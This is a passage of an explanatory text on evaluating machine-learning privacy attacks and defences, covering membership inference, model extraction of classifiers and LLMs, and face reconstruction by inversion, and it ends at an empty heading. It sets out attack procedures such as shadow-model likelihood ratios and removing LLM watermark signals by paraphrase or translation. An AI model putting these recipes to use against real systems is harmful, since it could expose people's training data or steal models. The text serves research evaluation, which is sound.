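To set up a membership test, an evaluator trains a model on a random half of a dataset. The examples in that half are members and the rest are non-members. The attacker receives examples one at a time, queries the model and guesses whether each one is a member.

The simplest attack uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker picks a threshold and calls every example with a loss below it a member. This can misclassify examples because some are easier than others. A typical photograph of a horse has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a very odd one may have a fairly high loss even after training.

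Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by working out, separately for each example, how a model behaves when it has and hasn't trained on that example. Their likelihood-ratio attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects data like the target's and trains many "shadow models" on random subsets. Half of the subsets contain the example in question and half don't.
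2. He records each shadow model's confidence p in the example's correct label and rescales it as φ = log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Raw confidences crowd together near 0 and 1, but the rescaled ones roughly follow a bell curve.
3. He fits one normal distribution to the models that trained on the example (IN) and another to those that didn't (OUT).
4. He queries the target model and calculates φ for the same example.
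5. He computes the ratio Λ and answers "member" if it exceeds a threshold:

Λ = (density of φ under IN) ÷ (density of φ under OUT)

Here are two invented photographs, with a standard deviation of 1 in every distribution:

| | Typical horse | Horse in a living room |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ, IN models | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Average φ, OUT models | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| φ from the target model | 7.0 (99.9% confident) | 5.0 (99.3% confident) |
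| Λ | 1.1 | 55 |

The target's confidence on the horse in the living room is stronger evidence of membership than its slightly higher confidence on the typical horse, because a model that hadn't been trained on the living-room horse would be very unlikely to be that confident about it. The target would probably be just as confident about the typical horse without having been trained on it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing. An attacker who looks only at the loss would still pick the typical horse as the likelier member, because the target is more confident about it.

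By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the exact likelihood ratio finds at least as many members as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The attack only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the model to one confidence score and assumes that such scores follow a normal distribution.

The attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every example, as long as each example is in half of the subsets. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256. One CIFAR-10 model took them six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. They also describe a version that needs less computation and uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train before knowing which examples to test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

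### Why average success misleads

Many researchers used to report the share of correct guesses when half of the examples are members of the training set. Suppose that an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random otherwise. It is right about 50.5% of members (1% plus half of the other 99%) and 50% of non-members, so it is right about 50.25% of all examples, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

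Another attack could reach 50.25% by guessing very slightly better than chance for everybody, but no single answer it gave would be reliable. If the first attack were run on a hospital's model trained on data from 100,000 patients, however, it would expose 1,000 of them for certain.

To tell such attacks apart, Carlini and colleagues recommend two rates:

true-positive rate = members called "member" ÷ all members

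false-positive rate = non-members called "member" ÷ all non-members

The evaluator sets the threshold so that the false-positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%, and reports the true-positive rate at that threshold. Random guessing would also give a true-positive rate of 0.1%, so a rate well above that means the model is leaking information. The evaluator also plots the whole curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which makes the region of low false-positive rates visible.

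On CIFAR-10, the loss attack was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attacker should be most confident are members of the training set, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its answer of "non-member" was always right. An attacker can therefore use it to show that someone's data were absent from the training set, though attackers seldom want to know this.

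The table compares this attack, by Yeom and colleagues, with later ones by Shokri, Long and Sablayrolles and their respective colleagues, all run under the same conditions on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% |
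| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Except for the likelihood-ratio attack, the attacks rank in nearly opposite order in the two columns. The attack of Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about unusual examples, so it has a poor average but finds more members than the others.

On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the likelihood-ratio attack correctly identified about 2,100 members and mislabelled 25 non-members as members. Judging each example against its own shadow models raised the true-positive rate from 0% to 1.7%, the rescaling and the bell curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying flipped and shifted versions of each image raised it to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, the attack's true-positive rate was 27.6%.

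The attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact size or training data. In one test, Carlini and colleagues attacked a network using shadow models of a different size, and the true-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%. Shadow models worked just as well when their training data didn't overlap with the target's, but less well when the data came from a different source.

Overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, only roughly predicted how vulnerable the model was to the attack. Some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how many training-set members the attack found. More accurate models also tended to leak more.

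### The most vulnerable example

A true-positive rate over a whole dataset is still an average over people, so it can hide a severe leak about one of them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. With 25,000 members, that person adds 0.004 percentage points to the true-positive rate. The defence gives that person no privacy, yet it would pass the usual test and would look even better on a larger dataset.

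This also happens with real data, though less severely. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to calculate a separate true-positive rate for every image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was about 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image, which the attack detected in practically every model trained on it. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

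Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so one evaluation instead uses "canaries", examples designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real example. It trains 64 models and puts each of 500 canaries into the training data of a random half of them. Guessing whether each canary was in each model's training data gives 32,000 guesses. Half of these are about canaries the model never saw, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 errors.

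Each canary has to be vulnerable independently of the others. If all 500 were boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and no single picture would stand out. For ordinary training, random wrong labels work well because they contain no pattern to learn. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images instead gave a rate of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

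### Five privacy defences and adapted attacks

Aerni and colleagues then tested five defences that have no proof of privacy. Four had passed peer review as privacy defences. The fifth was self-supervised learning, which the team included to show how an unusual training method can mislead an evaluator.

| Defence | How it is supposed to protect members | Canaries that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones in the same order | Mislabelled images |
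| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling below a set level | Mislabelled images |
| SELENA | Trains the final model on predictions by "teacher" models that never saw the image in question | Mislabelled images with a near-duplicate |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model on artificial images only | Mislabelled images |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns to describe images without using labels, then adds a simple classifier | Images of unfamiliar kinds |

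HAMP interferes with the likelihood-ratio attack much as gradient masking interferes with an evasion attack. The attack needs confidence scores, and HAMP's are random, so the standard version found only 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The evaluators nearly tripled that share by ignoring the scores and using the pattern of right and wrong labels the model gave to 18 flipped and shifted versions of each image.

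For self-supervised learning, the attack targeted the stage that describes images, because most of the training happens there. A model tends to give two altered versions of the same image more similar descriptions if it trained on that image. The attack found up to 65% of unfamiliar images, but it needed direct access to the descriptions. An attacker who saw only the final classifier's outputs did much worse on ordinary images, with a rate of 7.1%, compared with 5.8% for the standard attack.

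SELENA comes with a proof that its teacher models leak nothing about an image when the developer queries them only on that image. But a teacher that was not trained on an image may have been trained on a mislabelled near-duplicate of it, and then passes on the wrong label. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a rate of 13.8%, and those with a near-duplicate gave 52.7%, even though the near-duplicate was present only half the time. When it was always present, the attack was almost perfect. CIFAR-10 contains some such pairs, although SELENA's inventors had thought them unlikely in practice.

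Data-free distillation had the second-worst rate of the five on canaries, 72.2%, although it looked like one of the most private when the evaluators averaged over ordinary images. Earlier researchers had argued that it was private because its artificial images look nothing like the originals.

Across the five defences, the new tests gave rates from twice to more than fifty times as high as the usual tests did. All the tests used CIFAR-10, and a carefully labelled dataset with few unusual records might contain no record as exposed as a canary. Still, an owner who wants to promise privacy to each person has to account for the most unusual record in the data, and may not know which one that is.

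### Differentially private training and its accuracy cost

In ordinary training, the program averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. Differentially private training, in its usual form DP-SGD, changes each step:

1. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit. This is called clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the size of the batch.
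4. Move the parameters using this noisy average.

A mislabelled photograph might have a gradient fifty times as long as the clipping limit. Clipping would shorten that gradient by 98%, and the added noise would make it hard to tell whether the remaining 2% is present.

The parameter ε, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε, sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. This limit also bounds membership inference.

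Noise strong enough for a small ε also obscures useful patterns. Aerni and colleagues report that, with the techniques of 2024, a highly accurate CIFAR-10 model could not achieve even ε = 8. None of the papers on the five defences had compared its method with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy, so a new defence could easily appear to offer a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

The researchers made the comparison fairer by using modern training techniques and much less noise. The reduced noise leaves no useful privacy guarantee, since ε is above 3,000 for the version with at least 88% accuracy and above 100 million for the version with 91%. But the other defences have no proven guarantee either, and at similar accuracy one can compare how much information leaks under each defence. This also avoids deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

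DP-SGD clearly leaked less than other defences of similar accuracy. Those with accuracy close to 91% leaked at least 5.5 times as much as the version of DP-SGD with 91% accuracy. HAMP, which leaked the least of the other five defences, leaked ten times as much as the version of DP-SGD with 88% accuracy and was slightly less accurate.

Even this weak form of DP-SGD lowers accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Carlini and colleagues reached 92% after training on only half as many images, so the loss is probably at least one point for the 91% version and four for the 88% version. This is a rough estimate because the networks differ. SELENA and data-free distillation reached 92–93%, but DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable protection when Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to about 92%. They suggest that the last few points may depend on memorisation, because a model can sometimes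 classify a rare kind of image only by remembering a similar one from training.

As with robust accuracy, a better attack might still reveal more leakage from DP-SGD at these settings. The researchers tried three kinds of canary and reported the worst result. However, they used the standard likelihood-ratio attack because they knew of no adapted attack that does better when the attacker sees only the finished model.

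### Is membership inference a serious threat?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, think that this literature exaggerates the danger and leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for nothing. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks, which gave 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and asked whether each would work under realistic conditions:

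| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's accuracy is at most 10 points higher on its training data than on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published | 12 of 50 |
| At least 95% of the attacker's "member" answers are right when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 |
| The attack needs at most a moderate amount of computation | 5 of 13 attacks |

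No attack met all four conditions on any dataset.

The condition about right answers matters because a test with equal numbers of members and non-members flatters the attacker. If p is the share of candidates who are members, the share of "member" answers that are right is:

precision = (p × true-positive rate) ÷ [p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate]

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack has a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision is 99% if half the candidates are members, 90% if a tenth are, and 46% if one in a hundred is. The attacker can compensate by requiring stronger evidence. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack still finds 2.2% of members, and its precision is 99.6% if a tenth of the candidates are members. Jebreel and colleagues therefore count it as reliable, but it fails their assessment on CIFAR-10 because the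 target model was 9.5 points less accurate than the best one available and because the attack needs many shadow models.

Whether the attack takes too much computation depends on the model. Nobody is likely to train 256 copies of a large language model to find out about one document, but training 256 small image classifiers takes about a day. An owner auditing her own model also has more reason to do this than an outsider. More accurate models aren't obviously safer, since Carlini and colleagues found that the more accurate of their CIFAR-10 models leaked more.

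Jebreel and colleagues also make an argument that applies whatever the attack. If the training data are only a sample of the population, someone else may have the same known characteristics as the target, so the attacker can't be sure whose record he has found. If the data cover everybody, membership is no secret. This argument works well against an attacker who hopes to deduce a further fact, such as a salary, from a match, but less well where membership itself is the secret. Jebreel and colleagues accept that belonging to a dataset about addiction treatment can be sensitive in itself, and such datasets never cover everybody.

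Critics also object that the attacks often flag different records when a developer retrains the model. This is fair of the average result, but the worst cases are stable across retrained models. The most exposed CIFAR-10 image was detectable in 99.9% of the models that trained on it.

Another doubt is about what the attacker has detected. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a company on trial for training a model on private photographs. An auditor testifies that his attack identifies a certain photograph as a member and rarely wrongly identifies a photograph as one. The company then gathers similar photographs that it can't have used, perhaps because they are newer than the model, and asks the court to test the attack on them.

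Membership inference does badly when non-members closely resemble members of the training set. Rezaei and Liu found false-positive rates among similar non-members up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. If a network represents two images in almost the same way, its outputs for them are almost the same too, so an attacker who works from those outputs can hardly tell which image the network trained on. Ordinary tests miss this because the members that attacks find are often outliers, and a dataset like CIFAR-10 contains few images that resemble them. Rezaei and Liu obtained similar images by searching other public datasets, using a generative model, and altering a non-member until the network represented it like the member, though a court might consider the last method a trick.

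They conclude that current attacks are better at showing that a model memorised something of a certain kind than at identifying the record. Such evidence alone is too weak to convict the company. This limitation affects the canary tests less, because each canary is absent from half of the models, so the false-positive and true-positive rates are measured on the same examples.

### A copy's accuracy and its fidelity

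An attacker who copies a model may want either of two things. A competitor who plans to sell the copy cares about its accuracy, measured against the true labels. A spammer who wants to practise on the copy cares about its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target:

fidelity = (inputs on which copy and target agree) ÷ (inputs tested)

Suppose that a target spam filter misclassifies 30 of 1,000 test emails, and that an attacker makes two copies:

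| | Errors | Accuracy | Errors shared with the target | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 40 | 96% | 30 | 99% |
| Copy B | 30 | 97% | 0 | 94% |

Copy B is exactly as accurate as the target but makes none of the same mistakes, so it is useless for finding spam that the target lets through. Copy A is slightly less accurate but reproduces all of the target's mistakes.

A fidelity of 94% may not be evidence of copying. Two filters that are each 97% accurate and make independent errors agree on about 94% of emails, because both are usually right. An evaluator should therefore compare the copy's fidelity with that of a model the attacker could have trained without any queries.

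That comparison is the starting point of a curve of fidelity against queries. Here are invented results for a target that answers honestly and one that adds noise to its answers:

| Queries | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 94% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Noisy answers | 94% | 94% | 95% | 98% |

At 1,000 queries, the noise removes two of the three points that the attacker would have gained. At 10,000, it removes only one of five. The defence mostly increases the number of queries needed to copy the model, so it is more useful to an operator who can also limit queries. A study that reported only one query budget could make the defence look good or nearly useless, depending on the budget.

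### Six extraction attacks with 1,000 queries

Language models give open-ended answers, so evaluators can't measure a copy's fidelity just by counting how often it agrees with the target. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures the copy's accuracy on six sets of questions and scores its fidelity by how similar its open-ended answers are to the target's. They allowed each of six attacks 1,000 queries. In every attack, the attacker trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on answers from the target, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that returned only text.

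| Attack | How the attacker uses the queries | Average accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains directly on the answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Uses prompt templates and keeps only the extracted answer | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| SODA | Trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| QEDKS | Expands a few starting questions with templates and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
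| LoRD | Repeatedly compares the copy's attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Trains the copy against a program that tries to tell it from the target | 55.80% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching's copy solved problems as well as any other copy but didn't write like the target, presumably because the attacker keeps only the final answer. QEDKS's copy had the highest fidelity but lower accuracy. The more elaborate training methods of LoRD and GAD did no better overall than training directly on the answers. GAD's copy also repeated itself a lot, though it scored best on grade-school mathematics. Differences of a few hundredths of a point, such as those between the top three accuracies, are too small to be meaningful.

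The accuracies don't show how much the attackers stole, because the smaller model could already answer many such questions and the comparison doesn't include its score before the attack. In a separate test of four attacks, raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries left SeqKD's accuracy about the same, improved SODA's slightly and lowered that of the other two. This suggests that much of the ability was present before the attack.

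For SeqKD and SODA, fidelity fell sharply at 10,000 queries. A real attacker's best result can't get worse with a larger budget, because he can train on some of the answers and discard the rest. Liu and colleagues used the same training settings at every budget, so the fall may come from settings that don't suit the larger dataset. To estimate the threat, an evaluator would have to tune the training at each budget and report the best copy.

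### Which extraction defences held

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences at 1,000 queries, with Qwen models as target and copy. The defences have different aims, so each needs its own measure of success:

| Aim | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise suspicious queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT detected QEDKS but could hardly tell SeqKD from ordinary use |
| Make answers less useful for training | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | ADS weakened QEDKS but hardly affected SeqKD or SODA, DOGe had mixed effects, and Trace Rewriting did modest harm more consistently |
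| Hide a signal in the answers that the copy will inherit | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | The signal often failed to appear in the copy |
| Recognise a copy by its answers to test questions | DuFFin | It worked for QEDKS but not for SeqKD or SODA |

None of the defences gave strong protection against every attack. Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each answer before the customer sees it, came closest. An operator would still have to check how much the rewriting bothers honest customers.

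The defences succeeded mostly against QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions form an unusual pattern. Testing only QEDKS would have made these defences look much more effective. SeqKD is the simplest of the six attacks, and its queries come from a fixed pool of ordinary questions, so a detector has little to flag.

The benchmark also includes an attacker who tries to remove hidden signals. The attacker collects the protected answers, rewrites them by either paraphrasing them with DIPPER or translating them into French and back, and trains a SeqKD copy on the new text. Liu and colleagues trained a new copy each time and tested it for the signal, whereas evaluators often check only the rewritten text.

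Only Radioactivity allowed a real test of this evasion. ADFP's signal never reached the SeqKD copy, and GINSEW's score was no higher for a copy trained on protected answers than for one trained on clean answers, so there was nothing to remove. Both kinds of rewriting weakened Radioactivity's signal, and translation brought it closer to the level of an unprotected copy. These are the results for the copies:

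| Answers used for training | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 58.29% | 0.374 |
| Protected by Radioactivity | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Protected, then paraphrased | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Protected, then translated | 48.62% | 0.088 |

Liu and colleagues stress that evasion makes the attacker's model worse. Translation lowers its accuracy by more than nine points, paraphrasing by only two. Paraphrasing also more than halves the fidelity score, but that score rewards similar wording, which paraphrasing changes on purpose. A competitor who wants a capable model and doesn't care whether it sounds like the original might accept a two-point loss to make the copying harder to trace.

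## Testing one defence against several kinds of attack

Training an image classifier to resist evasion can help an attacker find out whose photographs were in its training data. A developer who measured only robust accuracy would miss this. Researchers can find such side effects by testing a defended model against attacks that its defence wasn't designed to stop.

### Why a defence affects other attacks

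Some defences have no effect outside their own class of attack. A perfect data sanitiser would remove all the poison, but a model trained on clean data is still vulnerable to evasion. Other defences change a property of the model that several attacks exploit. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed published side effects and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation are behind them. They measure memorisation for one training record at a time:

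memorisation = P(correct label after training with the record) − P(correct label after training without it)

If a network correctly labels a picture of a boat on land 90% of the time when trained on it and 10% of the time when trained without it, the picture's memorisation score is 0.8. Membership inference attacks exploit this difference. Watermarking also depends on it, because the owner trains the model on odd examples with chosen labels and later checks whether a suspected copy has learned them. Differentially private training reduces memorisation, so it should both hinder the attacker and weaken the owner's watermark.

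The survey also gives reasons to expect private training and adversarial training to conflict. Adversarial training makes the loss change more smoothly around the training examples and moves the decision boundary further from most of them, which makes evasion harder. According to studies cited by Duddu and colleagues, private training has the opposite effect on both the loss and the boundary. Adversarial training also makes it easier to tell a model's outputs on training examples from its outputs on other examples, which private training makes harder. A developer who combines the two may therefore get less robustness and less privacy than separate tests of each suggest.

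### Setting out a cross-test

A cross-test puts the defences in rows and the attacks in columns. Here are invented results for one image classifier:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success rate | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 5% | 95% | |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 93% | 14% | 87% | 8 points |
| Data sanitisation | 0% | 10% | 6% | 93% | 2 points |
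| Private training | 2% | 40% | 0.3% | 82% | 13 points |

Adversarial training does best in the first column, but it nearly triples the share of members that an attacker can identify. Averaging across a row would be meaningless because the columns use different units and a high number is good in some and bad in others, so the owner has to decide which attacks matter.

Each row must describe a single version of the defence. Adding more noise in private training reduces leakage but also lowers accuracy, so the evaluator can't combine the leakage of a high-noise version with the accuracy of a low-noise one. The evaluator also has to adapt the attacks in every column to the defence, even where nobody expects it to help. Otherwise a defence that happens to mask the gradient will seem to offer some protection against evasion.

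Filling in the table takes many training runs. The backdoor column needs models trained on poisoned data, and the membership column needs shadow models trained with the same defence. With five clean models, five poisoned ones and 64 shadow models, each row would take 74 runs.

### Nine kinds of evasion

Even within one class of attack, a defence against one attack may fail against another. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of evasion, each at 20 strengths. The types included colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG compression, and attacks limited by three different norms. None of the models had been trained on all nine.

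Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the researchers compared each model with a network that they had trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 × (accuracy of the tested model) ÷ (accuracy of the network trained against that attack)

The highest average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76, for a model trained against three norms at once with extra data. The highest worst-case score was only 3.30, for a different model. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, that model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, less than the 10% expected from guessing. The images were still recognisable, since the network trained against that attack classified about 30 times as many correctly.

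Changes that raised the average score didn't raise the worst-case score. In separate experiments, adding a million artificial training images raised the average but left the worst case about the same. Training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the models became more vulnerable to elastic warping. Larger networks, which usually help against a single known attack, often did worse here than smaller ones.

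These figures cover defences available in early 2023. For the norm-bounded attacks, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four components to save time. Stronger attacks could lower the accuracies, though the worst-case scores were already too low to drop much.

### Adversarial training and membership leakage

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference on models trained to resist evasion. Their simplest attack calls an image a member if the model is confident enough in its correct label. A second version first runs PGD on the image and then looks at the model's confidence in the altered image. The table gives the better of the two attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, with an evasion budget of 8/255:

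| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, training images | Accuracy under PGD, test images | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| PGD-based adversarial training | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 90.10% | 40.56% | 25.92% | 67.16% |
| Difference-based adversarial training | 87.99% | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

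Half the images were from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The advantage over guessing is usually doubled to put it on a scale from 0 to 100%. On that scale, it rose from 14.86% for ordinary training to 51.34% for PGD-based training, which also lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 percentage points.

The proposed explanation is that adversarial training keeps the loss low in a small region around each image, but only for images in the training set, so each of those images has more influence on the finished model. The resistance to PGD carries over poorly to new images, with accuracy under attack falling from 96% on training images to 47% on new ones. An attacker could therefore run PGD on an image and answer "member" if the model still classifies it correctly. This would give the right answer for 96.08% of members and 53.39% of non-members, or 74.7% on average,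 which is nearly as good as the best result in the table.

Further experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues applied PGD to none, half, three quarters and all of the training images, membership guesses were right 57%, 67%, 72% and 76% of the time. Raising the budget used in training from 2/255 to 8/255 also raised the share of correct guesses from 67% to 76%. When they retrained the networks without certain images, the robust network's confidence on those images changed more than the ordinary network's.

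More robustness doesn't always mean more leakage, though. The PGD-based and difference-based networks had almost the same robust accuracy, but the difference-based one leaked much less and had slightly better clean accuracy. Without the membership column, a developer would have had little reason to prefer it.

Leakage even fell in some cases. Three methods that train against a proven limit on the loss reduced correct membership guesses on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 57% to between 51% and 53%. But those networks classified only 75–90% of their training images correctly, so they had little chance to memorise them. When the researchers trained with one of these methods on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit, leakage rose above that of ordinary training.

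All these percentages are averages over members and non-members. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, warned that such averages may severely understate the risk. The 2019 experiments are good evidence that adversarial training can increase leakage, but a current test would also include the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

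### Reconstructing faces by model inversion

Membership inference requires the attacker to have a record already. In model inversion, he tries to reconstruct private data from the model. Much recent work is about classifiers that recognise people's faces, and gives the attacker full access to the classifier:

1. The attacker obtains a generator, a program trained on other faces that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face.
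2. He picks a person whom the classifier can recognise and feeds it a generated face.
3. He uses the classifier's gradient to change the list of numbers so that the classifier becomes more confident that the face belongs to that person.
4. He repeats this until the face stops improving.

The attack produces a likeness of the person rather than a copy of one training photograph. Evaluators score the reconstructions with a second classifier trained to recognise the same people. The attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions for which this classifier's top prediction is the intended person.

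Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found evidence against the assumption behind several defences that inversion works because the model retains too much information about its training images. They shuffled the labels of face photographs, so that a network could learn them only by memorising them. The network learned 99.6% of the labels, yet inversion failed. When they instead deleted about 98% of the pixels in each training photograph, inversion still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on the full photographs.

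The network trained on shuffled labels reproduces nearly all of those labels but classifies only 0.1% of test images correctly. Anyone who knew a record's shuffled label could therefore infer membership almost perfectly, but inversion recovered no recognisable face. This result conflicts, though perhaps only partly, with the view of Duddu and colleagues that memorisation makes training data easier to reconstruct. Some reconstruction attacks recover individual records, while this one recovers a person's general appearance.

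### Non-robust features

Torp and colleagues propose that inversion depends on which features the classifier uses. A robust feature, such as the shape of a nose, stays useful when someone changes the image slightly. A non-robust feature is a faint pattern that helps predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People can't see such patterns, so a reconstruction built from them won't look like anyone. If they are right, a defence that shifts a model towards non-robust features would hinder inversion but make evasion easier.

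The researchers ran AutoAttack on three inversion defences, with these results for one network design on a set of celebrity photographs:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005 | Inversion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Across 18 models, a formula based on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three tiny budgets accounted for about 95% of the variation in the success of inversion attacks. The formula didn't work for defences that interfere with the gradient the attacker follows.

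The practical loss of robustness is smaller than it looks in the table. An ε of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who has to submit such a file couldn't make a change that small. At the usual budget of 8/255, every model had a robust accuracy of 0%, including the undefended one, so adopting TL-DMI would hardly help an attacker who could already change each pixel by that much. The measurements do show what kind of features a model uses.

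To test for cause and effect, Torp and colleagues invented "anti-adversarial training". The method alters a photograph of one person until the network classifies it as someone else, then trains the network to give that wrong answer, which encourages it to rely on non-robust features. They trained ten networks and chose five at random for this treatment. Inversion succeeded 84% of the time on the untreated networks and 6.5% on the treated ones.

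### Adapting the inversion attack

The formula's failure on gradient-suppressing defences could mean that those defences escape the trade-off, or that the attack had failed for technical reasons. To find out which, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger. They also rescored the faces from the standard attack with a second evaluator, which had been through adversarial training and so relied more on visible features. The percentages are success rates on the celebrity photographs:

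| Target model | Standard attack | Best of standard and adapted attacks | Standard attack, second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

NegLS and Trap-MID both suppress or misdirect the gradient. Two simple changes to the attack removed most of NegLS's apparent protection, much as adaptive attacks have done to defences against evasion. The NegLS model still leaked less than the undefended model under the same attacks.

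The measured effect of adversarial training depends on which evaluator scores the reconstructed faces. Inversion success falls from 82% to 68% under the standard evaluator but rises from 46% to 93% under the second. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as ground truth. The second may score faces from adversarially trained models higher because it relies on similar features, so asking people to match the reconstructions to real photographs would be a useful check.

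The researchers then fitted the formula again, using the undefended models and the three original defences, and tried it on five other defences and three ordinary training methods. These are the pseudo-R² values, which measure how well the formula predicted leakage for the new models (1 would be perfect):

| | Standard evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 0.598 | 0.701 |
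| Best of standard and adapted attacks | 0.655 | 0.740 |

The trade-off therefore looks more general when the attack is stronger, although changing the evaluator improved the fit more than changing the attack did. The fair comparison is between 0.598 and 0.740, because the much lower starting value in the paper, 0.317, comes from applying the formula of Torp and colleagues with its original coefficients.

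### What a correlation across models can show

A correlation like this can help a developer decide which models to examine first, because measuring robustness doesn't require running an inversion attack. But it is a poor substitute for running the attack, because even with both changes, the formula's typical error was about 16 percentage points.

The correlation also can't show that making a model more robust would make it leak more, since something else about the training could affect both. The 48 models that Smith and colleagues analysed aren't independent evidence, because they come from 12 training methods, each used with two datasets and two network designs. Future defences may not follow the pattern found among existing ones. One practical defence that kept its robustness and still resisted adapted inversion attacks would refute a universal trade-off, and Smith and colleagues leave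 open whether anyone can build one.

The experiment with ten networks is better evidence of cause, because the networks that received anti-adversarial training were chosen at random. The training could still have changed something besides the features. A failure of the standard attack is a less likely explanation, since the adapted attacks did no better against anti-adversarial training on the celebrity photographs, where the attack success rate stayed at 5.8%.

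### Conflicts, benefits and gaps

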